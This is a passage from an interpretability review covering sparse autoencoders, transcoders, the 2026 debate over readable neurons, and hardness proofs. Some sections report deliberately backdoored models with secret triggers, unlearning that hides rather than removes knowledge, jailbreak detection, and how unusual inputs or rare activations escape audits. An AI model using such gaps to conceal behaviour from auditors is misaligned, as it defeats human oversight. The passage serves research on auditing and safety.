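Training compute gives a more useful scale. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so a small rise in an already low loss can cancel the gain from most of the training compute. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.2, inserting the SAE has cancelled the benefit of the other 90%. Gao and colleagues reported that their GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10%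 of GPT-4's compute.

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq made similar estimates from published curves relating loss to compute. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs leave a model with 1% to 10% of its effective compute, or even less, and knew of none that did better than the GPT-4 SAE. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, but studying a circuit requires several SAEs at once.

The conversion is rough because the right curve for a given model is hard to find. Also, 10% of the compute does not mean 10% of the features, because an SAE could miss many rare features and raise the loss only slightly. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) proposes adjusting the language model to fit its SAE, though the SAE would then explain a slightly different model.

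### Noise or the wrong shape

Making SAEs larger removes some of the error. But when Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the error at different sizes, it fitted much better if they included a constant amount of error that no increase in size would remove. By their formula for GPT-4, an SAE with unlimited latents, 128 of them active at a time, would still leave about 18% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

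They suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. Noise would support the pessimists, while structure that an SAE cannot express would only mean researchers need a better tool. An SAE represents each feature as a single direction with varying strength. The circles in the modular-addition networks don't fit this form because each one spans two dimensions, so an SAE would have to split it into many separate directions. Researchers have found circular representations in language models too.

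Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave when they reconstruct a model's activations. They took published SAEs for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they fitted a linear regression to predict the error from the original activations. The regressions predicted about half of the error, with a range from 15% to 72%. They call the rest nonlinear error.

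In the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same number of active latents had less of the predictable error but about as much nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were harder to interpret. The nonlinear part therefore probably contains fewer ordinary features that a larger SAE would find than the predictable part does.

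Noise would produce an error that stays constant as SAEs grow, but so could structure whose shape does not suit SAEs. The error's effect on the model's predictions helps distinguish the two. When Engels and colleagues added back either the nonlinear part of the error or the rest of it, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part added. The nonlinear part therefore contains something the model uses. In the modular-addition network, by contrast, deleting the unexplained remainder improved the predictions. In the model Engels and colleagues studied, SAEs on earlier components could also predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, which would be impossible if that error were pure noise arising at that layer.

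*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) adds evidence that the error is not irreducible noise. It reports that SAEs of standard size left very little error of either kind when trained on a single narrow domain, medical text. If all of a network's activations contained a fixed amount of noise, those for medical text should contain it too. The error more likely arises because the features of all kinds of text are too many and too varied for one SAE of ordinary size to capture.

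SAEs can also fail when there is no noise and the features have exactly the form SAEs assume. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by summing about 20 feature vectors at a time from a set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best, TopK, found 43%. Some of what SAEs leave unexplained in real networks could therefore come from SAEs settling on a poor solution, and a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the latents are the network's own features.

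### Different seeds, different features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, which suggests that SAEs don't uncover a fixed set. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the small model Pythia-160m, each with 32,768 latents, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They paired up the latents to maximize total similarity and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

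Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted well when it would activate, but the other SAE had no similar latent. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with the penalty had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not the list of features the model uses.

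Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others, but most latents reappeared nearly always and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

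The arrows of the unstable latents changed from seed to seed, but the region they covered was similar. If a network stores something on a flat sheet, two SAEs can both cover the sheet while choosing different arrows within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this by planting features in artificial data. The SAEs recovered the correct region but not the individual features. This favours the wrong-shape reading, because we would have no reason to expect the region to reappear if the cause were noise in the network. But the region spans roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so two regions of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. Unstable latents also have little effect on predictions, so their instability can't account for most of the lost compute.

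### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether readable latents show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. In one common method for scoring a latent, a language model writes an explanation based on passages where the latent is active, then uses that explanation to predict where else the latent will be active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

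A random network has learned nothing, so the readable patterns must come from the text or the architecture. Words are already sparse and meaningful, and even random layers preserve much of that structure. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while latents from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as more abstract features would.

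Korznikov and colleagues made part of the SAE random instead. In one version they started the decoder's arrows in random directions and never let them move far. They also tried fixing the arrows completely, and fixing the encoder. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on four standard measures:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
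|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Even simple clustering does well on the first measure. In a weekend experiment reported in *stefanhex's shortform*, replacing each activation with the average of its cluster explained 72–87% of the variation, about as much as basic SAEs do. stefanhex does not take this result as evidence for or against SAEs. Together, these controls weaken the case that SAEs really explain the part of a network they appear to explain. They don't show that trained networks lack readable features, because the same measures would not detect such features even if an SAE had found them.

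### Detecting harmful requests

A tool can be useful without finding the true features, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using SAEs to detect harmful user requests to a Gemma chat model, and reported the results in 2025. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind, including new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful.

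The rival method was a linear probe, which learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples and adds up the weighted activations. It performed almost perfectly, even on the new kinds of request. A detector that used only one SAE latent could not fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 latents fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new requests, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

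The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, and it too did worse on the new requests. Some of the information about harmful intent was therefore in the part that the SAE had discarded, which suggests that this part is not only noise. Smith and colleagues could not say whether the SAE had missed a feature for harmful intent or the model has no single feature for it. They cut back their basic research on SAEs, citing this result and similar failures elsewhere.

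*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported one of those failures. SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. The DeepMind team did find SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in its data, such as formatting differences that gave away the right answer, but Kantamneni and colleagues achieved similar results with simpler methods.

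### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An SAE describes what a network represents at one point, but not how the network computes it. Transcoders are meant to fill this gap. A transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's outputs from the inputs to the layer's neurons, using a larger set of latents, few of which are active at once. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* reports that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and readability. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

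They used these to draw attribution graphs. Each graph shows which latents were active on one prompt and how much each one contributed to later latents and to the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, some latents promote answers of roughly the right size. Another responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

When a transcoder replaced all the neurons in an 18-layer model, the model gave the same next word as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Haiku. To draw a graph, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed on that prompt. This guarantees that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right. Each correction appears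 in the graph as an error node, which influences later latents but has no inputs and no interpretation.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of each graph depends on error nodes. In a representative graph, latents and the words of the prompt supplied 80% of the input to other nodes, weighted by importance. But they could trace only 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The second figure is lower because losses compound along a path, so if each step keeps 80%, two steps keep 64%.

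On unusual inputs, the errors can hide everything researchers want to explain. When the researchers gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph therefore could not show how the model had recognised the request. Attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs, so an average error rate is a poor guide to how well the method would work for safety.

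The graphs also leave out how attention heads determine which tokens to attend to. When Haiku was asked which year World War II ended and given three options, it picked the right letter, but the graph didn't show how it identified 1945 as the correct answer. People can also mislabel latents. Even for addition, where the researchers could test every input, they first labeled the latent for 6 plus 9 as detecting any sum ending in 5.

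The explained part of a graph may also be unfaithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known circuit of several steps, which the transcoder rewrote as a sum of one-step circuits. The rewritten version reproduced the model's behaviour but not the steps that produced it, and the sparsity penalty encouraged the change. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar effect on a prompt about Copenhagen, where ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven steps that the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. Rewarding simplicity can therefore produce shorter graphs that are easier to read but less faithful to the network.

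### SAEs in late 2026

On balance, the evidence suggests that SAEs leave part of the network unexplained because they are a poor tool, rather than because that part is irreducible noise. The unexplained part affects predictions, contains information about harmful intent, and shrinks when an SAE covers a narrower domain. Some of it could still be noise, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose SAE that removes the nonlinear error. Even a better tool might not give a short explanation, because the explanation would still have to include the particulars of the world that Lillicrap and Kording described.

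Feature lists also have trouble with concepts at different levels of generality. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them, only narrower ones active on some. Larger transcoders split such concepts more finely. In a related problem called absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one, so a latent for US cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design that learns general latents alongside specific ones, have reduced this problem.

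Researchers still use SAEs, but with more modest aims. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that his DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would judge methods by whether they help with specific safety tasks. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives SAEs and transcoders a central place among methods for finding features, but lists duplicated latents, absorption and instability across seeds among their known failures. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the attribution-graph method, with public tools for small open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Other researchers have returned to studying neurons directly or begun training language models with readable features built in.

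## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons are readable

SAEs became popular because researchers believed that a network's own neurons were too mixed to study. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish this belief, gave it up. Cammarata works at the AI company Goodfire and earlier helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its best-known evidence and that most neurons do something a person can describe. If so, researchers can study a network directly instead of first training a second model to untangle it. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis.

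The debate since then has often conflated three claims that need different evidence: that researchers can describe what each neuron does, that they can follow how the neurons together produce an answer, and that they can use this to predict whether a model will do something dangerous. The new evidence is fairly good for the first claim and much weaker for the other two.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it gains if people believe that networks can be read. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Cammarata's work particularly interested Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But Goodfire's business doesn't depend on neurons being readable. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Goodfire's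 chief executive Eric Ho had presented SAEs as a breakthrough in resolving superposition, which Cammarata now thinks was mostly the wrong diagnosis.

### Cats, cars and dogs

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The neuron responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition was the cause, many other pairings would have worked almost as well, so a researcher would learn almost nothing about how the network works from knowing which things share a neuron.

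Cammarata now says that the neuron detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, explains how he reached this conclusion. Researchers had been interpreting neurons with synthetic images, which a program adjusts step by step until they activate the neuron as strongly as possible. Because the network's training pictures included many cats and dogs, the synthetic images picked up whiskers and fur as a side effect. Cammarata's team kept the synthesis close to activation patterns that real images produce, and also looked at what lowered the neuron's value. Fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat raised it, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it.

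Almost any two objects share some shape, so a V that fits both cats and cars would prove little by itself. The flames and the fireboat are better evidence because nobody who believed in a cat-and-car neuron would have expected them.

The other famous example appeared in *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper that Cammarata wrote with Chris Olah and others. It described a car detector that seemed to pass its signal to a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car signal in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 雷峰网's account of the essay, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, and their output feeds the circuits for both cars and dogs. The two researchers showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published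 example. A widely held view therefore rested on less evidence than its influence suggested, though this alone doesn't make the opposite view true.

### Neurons that branch

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as a replacement for superposition. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds others during training, each growing out of an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron would look polysemantic to someone who saw only the first and last of these, but following it through training would show a reason for each step.

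Superposition and recursive generalization are competing explanations of why things share a neuron. Under superposition, the grouping is arbitrary and researchers have to undo it before they can study anything, whereas under recursive generalization it is evidence about how the network categorizes its inputs. Cammarata first encountered the latter idea in a paper he co-wrote in 2021, but he could not follow neurons through training at the time. He has since done so, and he says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons of a retrained InceptionV1.

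One danger is that a chain with enough links can connect any two things. 雷峰网 describes a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers and eventually responds to dogs in flower fields and to broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but nobody who knew only the starting point would have predicted the broccoli. A neuron's history can therefore explain its responses without shortening the list of them. This is better than an arbitrary mixture, but anyone interpreting the neuron must still learn the particulars, much as with the balloons in Lillicrap and Kording's example.

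Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. He took an early layer of InceptionV1 with 480 neurons, cut it to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The signal had no way around this layer, so all the information used by later layers had to pass through those 10 neurons. Each neuron covered a broader category rather than a mix of unrelated features. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten separate curve detectors, and two others handled circles.

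This result supports Cammarata's position, but the layer may be an easy test. Elhage and colleagues found superposition when features were rare, and curves are common in photographs. A layer whose features seldom occur, such as one that stores facts about obscure people, would be a harder test.

### A legible last layer

The last layer of InceptionV1 had looked the worst, with almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the neurons look harder to interpret than they were. When Cammarata retrained the network using newer methods that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

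Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. He calls this the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. A feeling of understanding is weaker evidence than the deletion and replacement tests that Nanda and colleagues ran on their modular-addition network, but the comparison still counts against the idea that trained networks have to be messy. These changes helped the network learn, and it also became easier to read, though nobody made them for that purpose.

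There is also older evidence that studying single neurons misses some of this network's features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the network's early layers revealed curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had found among the neurons. The SAE latents also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. For example, a curve at an angle between two neurons' preferred angles might partly activate both, in which case the pair represents the feature and neither neuron does so alone.

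Cammarata's own results were less favourable to SAEs. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises the essay as saying that the SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. 雷峰网 adds that the SAE features responded several times more broadly than the neurons. The two sets of findings are hard to reconcile, and Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

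### From 1.7% to 90%

The figure that attracted the most attention concerns Qwen3-32B, an open language model. To see what it counts, one needs to know that neurons in recent language models differ slightly from the kind described earlier. Each computes two sums of its inputs instead of one, and multiplies them after passing the first, called the gate, through a function named SiLU:

activation = SiLU(gate) × second sum

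SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If the gate is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when the second sum is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate is −3, the activation stays within 0.3 of zero for either second sum. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles.

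From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Models with up to trillions of weights gave similar results. A neuron counts as clean here even if each pole has a different job.

The figures also depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations the investigator includes and on what counts as one job. One neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and his associates. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. The Titanic neuron also seemed to have some unrelated jobs, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the automatic tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata cautions against relying too heavily on the percentages, and says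 he kept them because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of their one-layer model 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The gain since then looks enormous, but the models, tools and scoring methods all differ, so it is unclear from these figures how much of it comes from cleaner neurons and how much from better ways of describing them.

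### Testing the descriptions

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reported more careful measurements. Its five authors, including Cammarata, all work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into blocks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a component called the router chooses a few experts to use. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total in each layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

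The strongest 320 neurons change from token to token, so the other 92% can't be permanently removed from the model. But an investigator looking at one token can ignore most neurons with only a modest increase in loss. That increase may still matter, as Gao and colleagues showed by converting loss into training compute.

The researchers then sorted each neuron's strong activations into groups called modes, according to which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

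They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it predicted the neuron's behaviour. Given the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this fairly easy, because telling a passage about Colorado from one about cookery takes less precision than telling it from one about Utah. Accuracy on a test like this can also overstate how good a description is if the neuron seldom fires. If a neuron fired in one passage out of 1,000, and the second model was right 95% of the time both when it fired and when it didn't, the model would wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one it flagged correctly.

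Simulation is a more demanding test. The researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then filled in activations that a model had guessed from the description alone. When the neuron is strongly active, the guesses undid 73% of the damage that the method could have undone. For example, if switching off the neuron did 100 units of damage and the best possible guesses would undo 80, these guesses undid about 58. The descriptions were also good enough for a model to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is perhaps the most convincing result, because the descriptions had to hold on text that wasn't used to write them.

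Heap and colleagues found that SAE latents from random networks scored about as well on interpretability as those from trained ones. A readable description may therefore predict when a neuron fires without capturing anything the network learned. The simulation test is less open to this objection because it measures the effect on the model's own predictions.

### Reading a neuron by what it adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. Whatever its inputs, a neuron adds its output vector w, a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. When the activation is negative, it adds a negative multiple of w.

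To translate w into words they used a method called the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, a personal write-up of experiments with the method, explains how it works. One nudges the residual stream at a given layer, records how the final layer moves in response, and averages over many texts to get a matrix J. A second matrix, U, converts the final layer into a score for each possible next word, so the neuron's contribution is:

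word scores = U × J × w

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why this helps. It adds "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and the New Testament if judged by its inputs, but it has one simple function if judged by its output. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

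Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so its description doesn't have to change from one layer to the next. The 1% figure covers single cases, so a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and something else in another. J is an average over many texts, so it may give the wrong answer for an unusual one.

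This and Goodfire's work are fairly strong evidence that people can describe most neurons in current language models, at least when the neurons are strongly active on ordinary text. The old view that nearly every neuron is an arbitrary mixture looks wrong for these models.

### From single neurons to a whole computation

Even when each neuron can be described, researchers still have to find out how the neurons combine. A formula for each neuron in the modular-addition network would not have been enough to reveal that the network adds by rotation. Nanda and colleagues had to work out how the waves fitted together. A large language model has far more parts, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the fact is readable but spread across them.

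inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons are involved in predicting a token. The group took the 2.9% rise in loss from the Goodfire paper as a fixed allowance and asked how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within it. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, 17 of them dense, meaning that they use all their neurons on every token. In every dense family the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons available grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

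| Dense family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may arise because the allowance is 2.9% of the loss, and larger models start with a lower loss. The allowance is 0.087 for a loss of 3.0 but 0.058 for a loss of 2.0. Keeping the strongest neurons is also a crude method, and a better one might need fewer. Still, correcting for both seems unlikely to reduce the 286,000 neurons to a number a person could follow. They form about 40 billion pairs, and someone would have to identify the minority that matter.

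inneratom-ai also had doubts about the sparsity figure in the Goodfire paper. Tigges and colleagues had left one block of neurons untouched, the shared expert, which works on every token. With the shared expert counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons and not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it needed 12% to stay within the same allowance.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, each neuron in that expert receives only a narrow range of text and will seem selective for that reason alone. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the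 token. It invited objections from Goodfire, which had not replied under the post by early December 2026, and is preparing a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

Researchers rarely need to explain everything that happens on a token, and an explanation of one behaviour can be much smaller. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful. In a reply to Africa, J Bostock pointed out that readable neurons would let researchers trace circuits in the original network without training transcoders. This would remove one source of the error nodes that covered much of Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs, but it would not make the remaining graph small.

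### Where the tangle might be instead

Linsefors (2026) agrees with Cammarata about neurons but argues, in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, that something like superposition exists in the residual stream. The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, because every layer reads from it and writes to it. It has only a few thousand numbers, while a large model can have more than a million neurons. Linsefors also argues that if superposition occurred everywhere, interference would produce too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. As further evidence, Linsefors notes that Goodfire's published method for splitting a model into subcomponents found fewer active subcomponents than there were neurons.

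If this is right, the interference that Olah and colleagues described could still make the connections between readable neurons hard to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains how it can mislead an investigator. Suppose one neuron writes along arrow A from the earlier three-feature example and another reads along arrow B. The connection between them is the dot product of the two arrows, −1/2, even if the neurons are unrelated. An investigator who reads the weights will find strong connections between components that are never active on the same text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens.

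To find ways to recognise such connections, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model, broke it into its connections, and scored each one by how strongly it affects the output and whether that effect helps. If this works in large models, researchers could delete the connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and keep the real circuit. The study covers only a tiny network so far, and it supports the more cautious view that clean components don't guarantee a computation anyone can follow.

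The sharpest public criticism of Cammarata's essay was also about the whole network. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which draws on MIT Technology Review's reporting. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, because a person could know the job of nearly every neuron and still understand very little of how a model writes a proof or decides to refuse a request. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

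The November paper, which came after these three responses, answers part of Potts's complaint by providing measurements to support the claim about individual neurons. Hilton's complaint is harder to answer. Cammarata partly accepts it, saying that some readers had taken the claims too far and that the news was limited and not a full solution. Africa likewise describes the most optimistic version, in which reading neurons provides most of what is needed for interpretability, as highly speculative.

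### Predicting dangerous behaviour

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety. They picked neurons whose inputs and outputs looked relevant and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as SAEs had in Smith and colleagues' experiments. But the neurons needed no labels or extra training, which would be an advantage where nobody has examples of the danger. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

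The auditing results bear more directly on Krueger's doubt that partial understanding is enough. Shone and Dunlap took models that researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when it meets a secret trigger. They compared each neuron before and after this training, and the differences helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also examined "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how it was hidden.

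These successes came from partial understanding, as Greenblatt and Nanda had predicted. However, the auditor had an original model for comparison, and someone had planted the behaviour for the auditor to find. A developer checking whether a new model is safe has neither advantage. The developer also needs to know that nothing dangerous is present, and He and colleagues found that this kind of claim took far more resources to establish. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2–4% of them are not understood, between 40,000 and 80,000 remain unexplained.

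Averages can also hide important behaviour that occurs rarely. Suppose a hidden behaviour depends on weak activations that matter on one token in 10,000, and that setting them to zero raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss then rises by only 0.0005, or 0.025% of a loss of 2.0. Setting weak activations to zero could therefore remove the whole mechanism and still pass a test that tolerates a 2.9% rise.

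testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a broader version of this point. People want interpretability because models behave unexpectedly in new situations, so the choice of test text decides how much a good result is worth. The post congratulates Goodfire on the work but asks which prompts and documents it used. It then suggests harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and odd strings known to make models malfunction. Ameisen and colleagues had already seen their method fail on one such input, the malware request with scrambled spelling.

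It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should help an investigator predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would. Shone and Dunlap's audits come closest to meeting this standard, because nobody can find a backdoor by reading prompts that don't contain its trigger.

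## Proofs about how hard it is to explain a network

To explain a behaviour, researchers have to find the neurons that produce it. A network with only 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible groups of neurons, so nobody can try them all. Theorists have proved that for several kinds of explanation, no fast method, present or future, can work on every network. But "every network" includes networks that training would never produce, so the proofs don't settle whether a fast method could work on the ones people use.

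### What makes a problem hard

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the work of solving it grows with its size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The first method runs in *polynomial time*, and a problem counts as tractable if some polynomial-time method solves it.

A sudoku solution is quick to check but can be slow to find. The class NP contains the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check in this way, and its hardest problems are called NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all of them. The results below assume, as most theorists do, that no such method exists.

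The results also concern the worst case. Every fast method must fail on some networks, but the proofs don't show how common those networks are. Training a network is hard in the worst case too. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts Blum and Rivest's 1992 theorem that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights let a network of three neurons classify a set of examples correctly. Developers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights, so a hardness proof alone doesn't show that explaining trained networks is hopeless.

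### Four questions about one decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three types of model by how hard their decisions are to explain. All three take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no output. The first is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. The second is a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that branches can rejoin and no path tests the same input twice. The third is a multilayer network of ReLU neurons.

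Take a linear classifier for loan applications. It gives 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings and 1 for a clean credit record, and approves anyone with at least 3 points. An applicant who has all three scores 6. Barceló and colleagues' four questions would then be:

- Minimum change: how few inputs have to change to reverse the decision? Here it takes two, such as losing both the job and the savings. No single change brings the total below 3.
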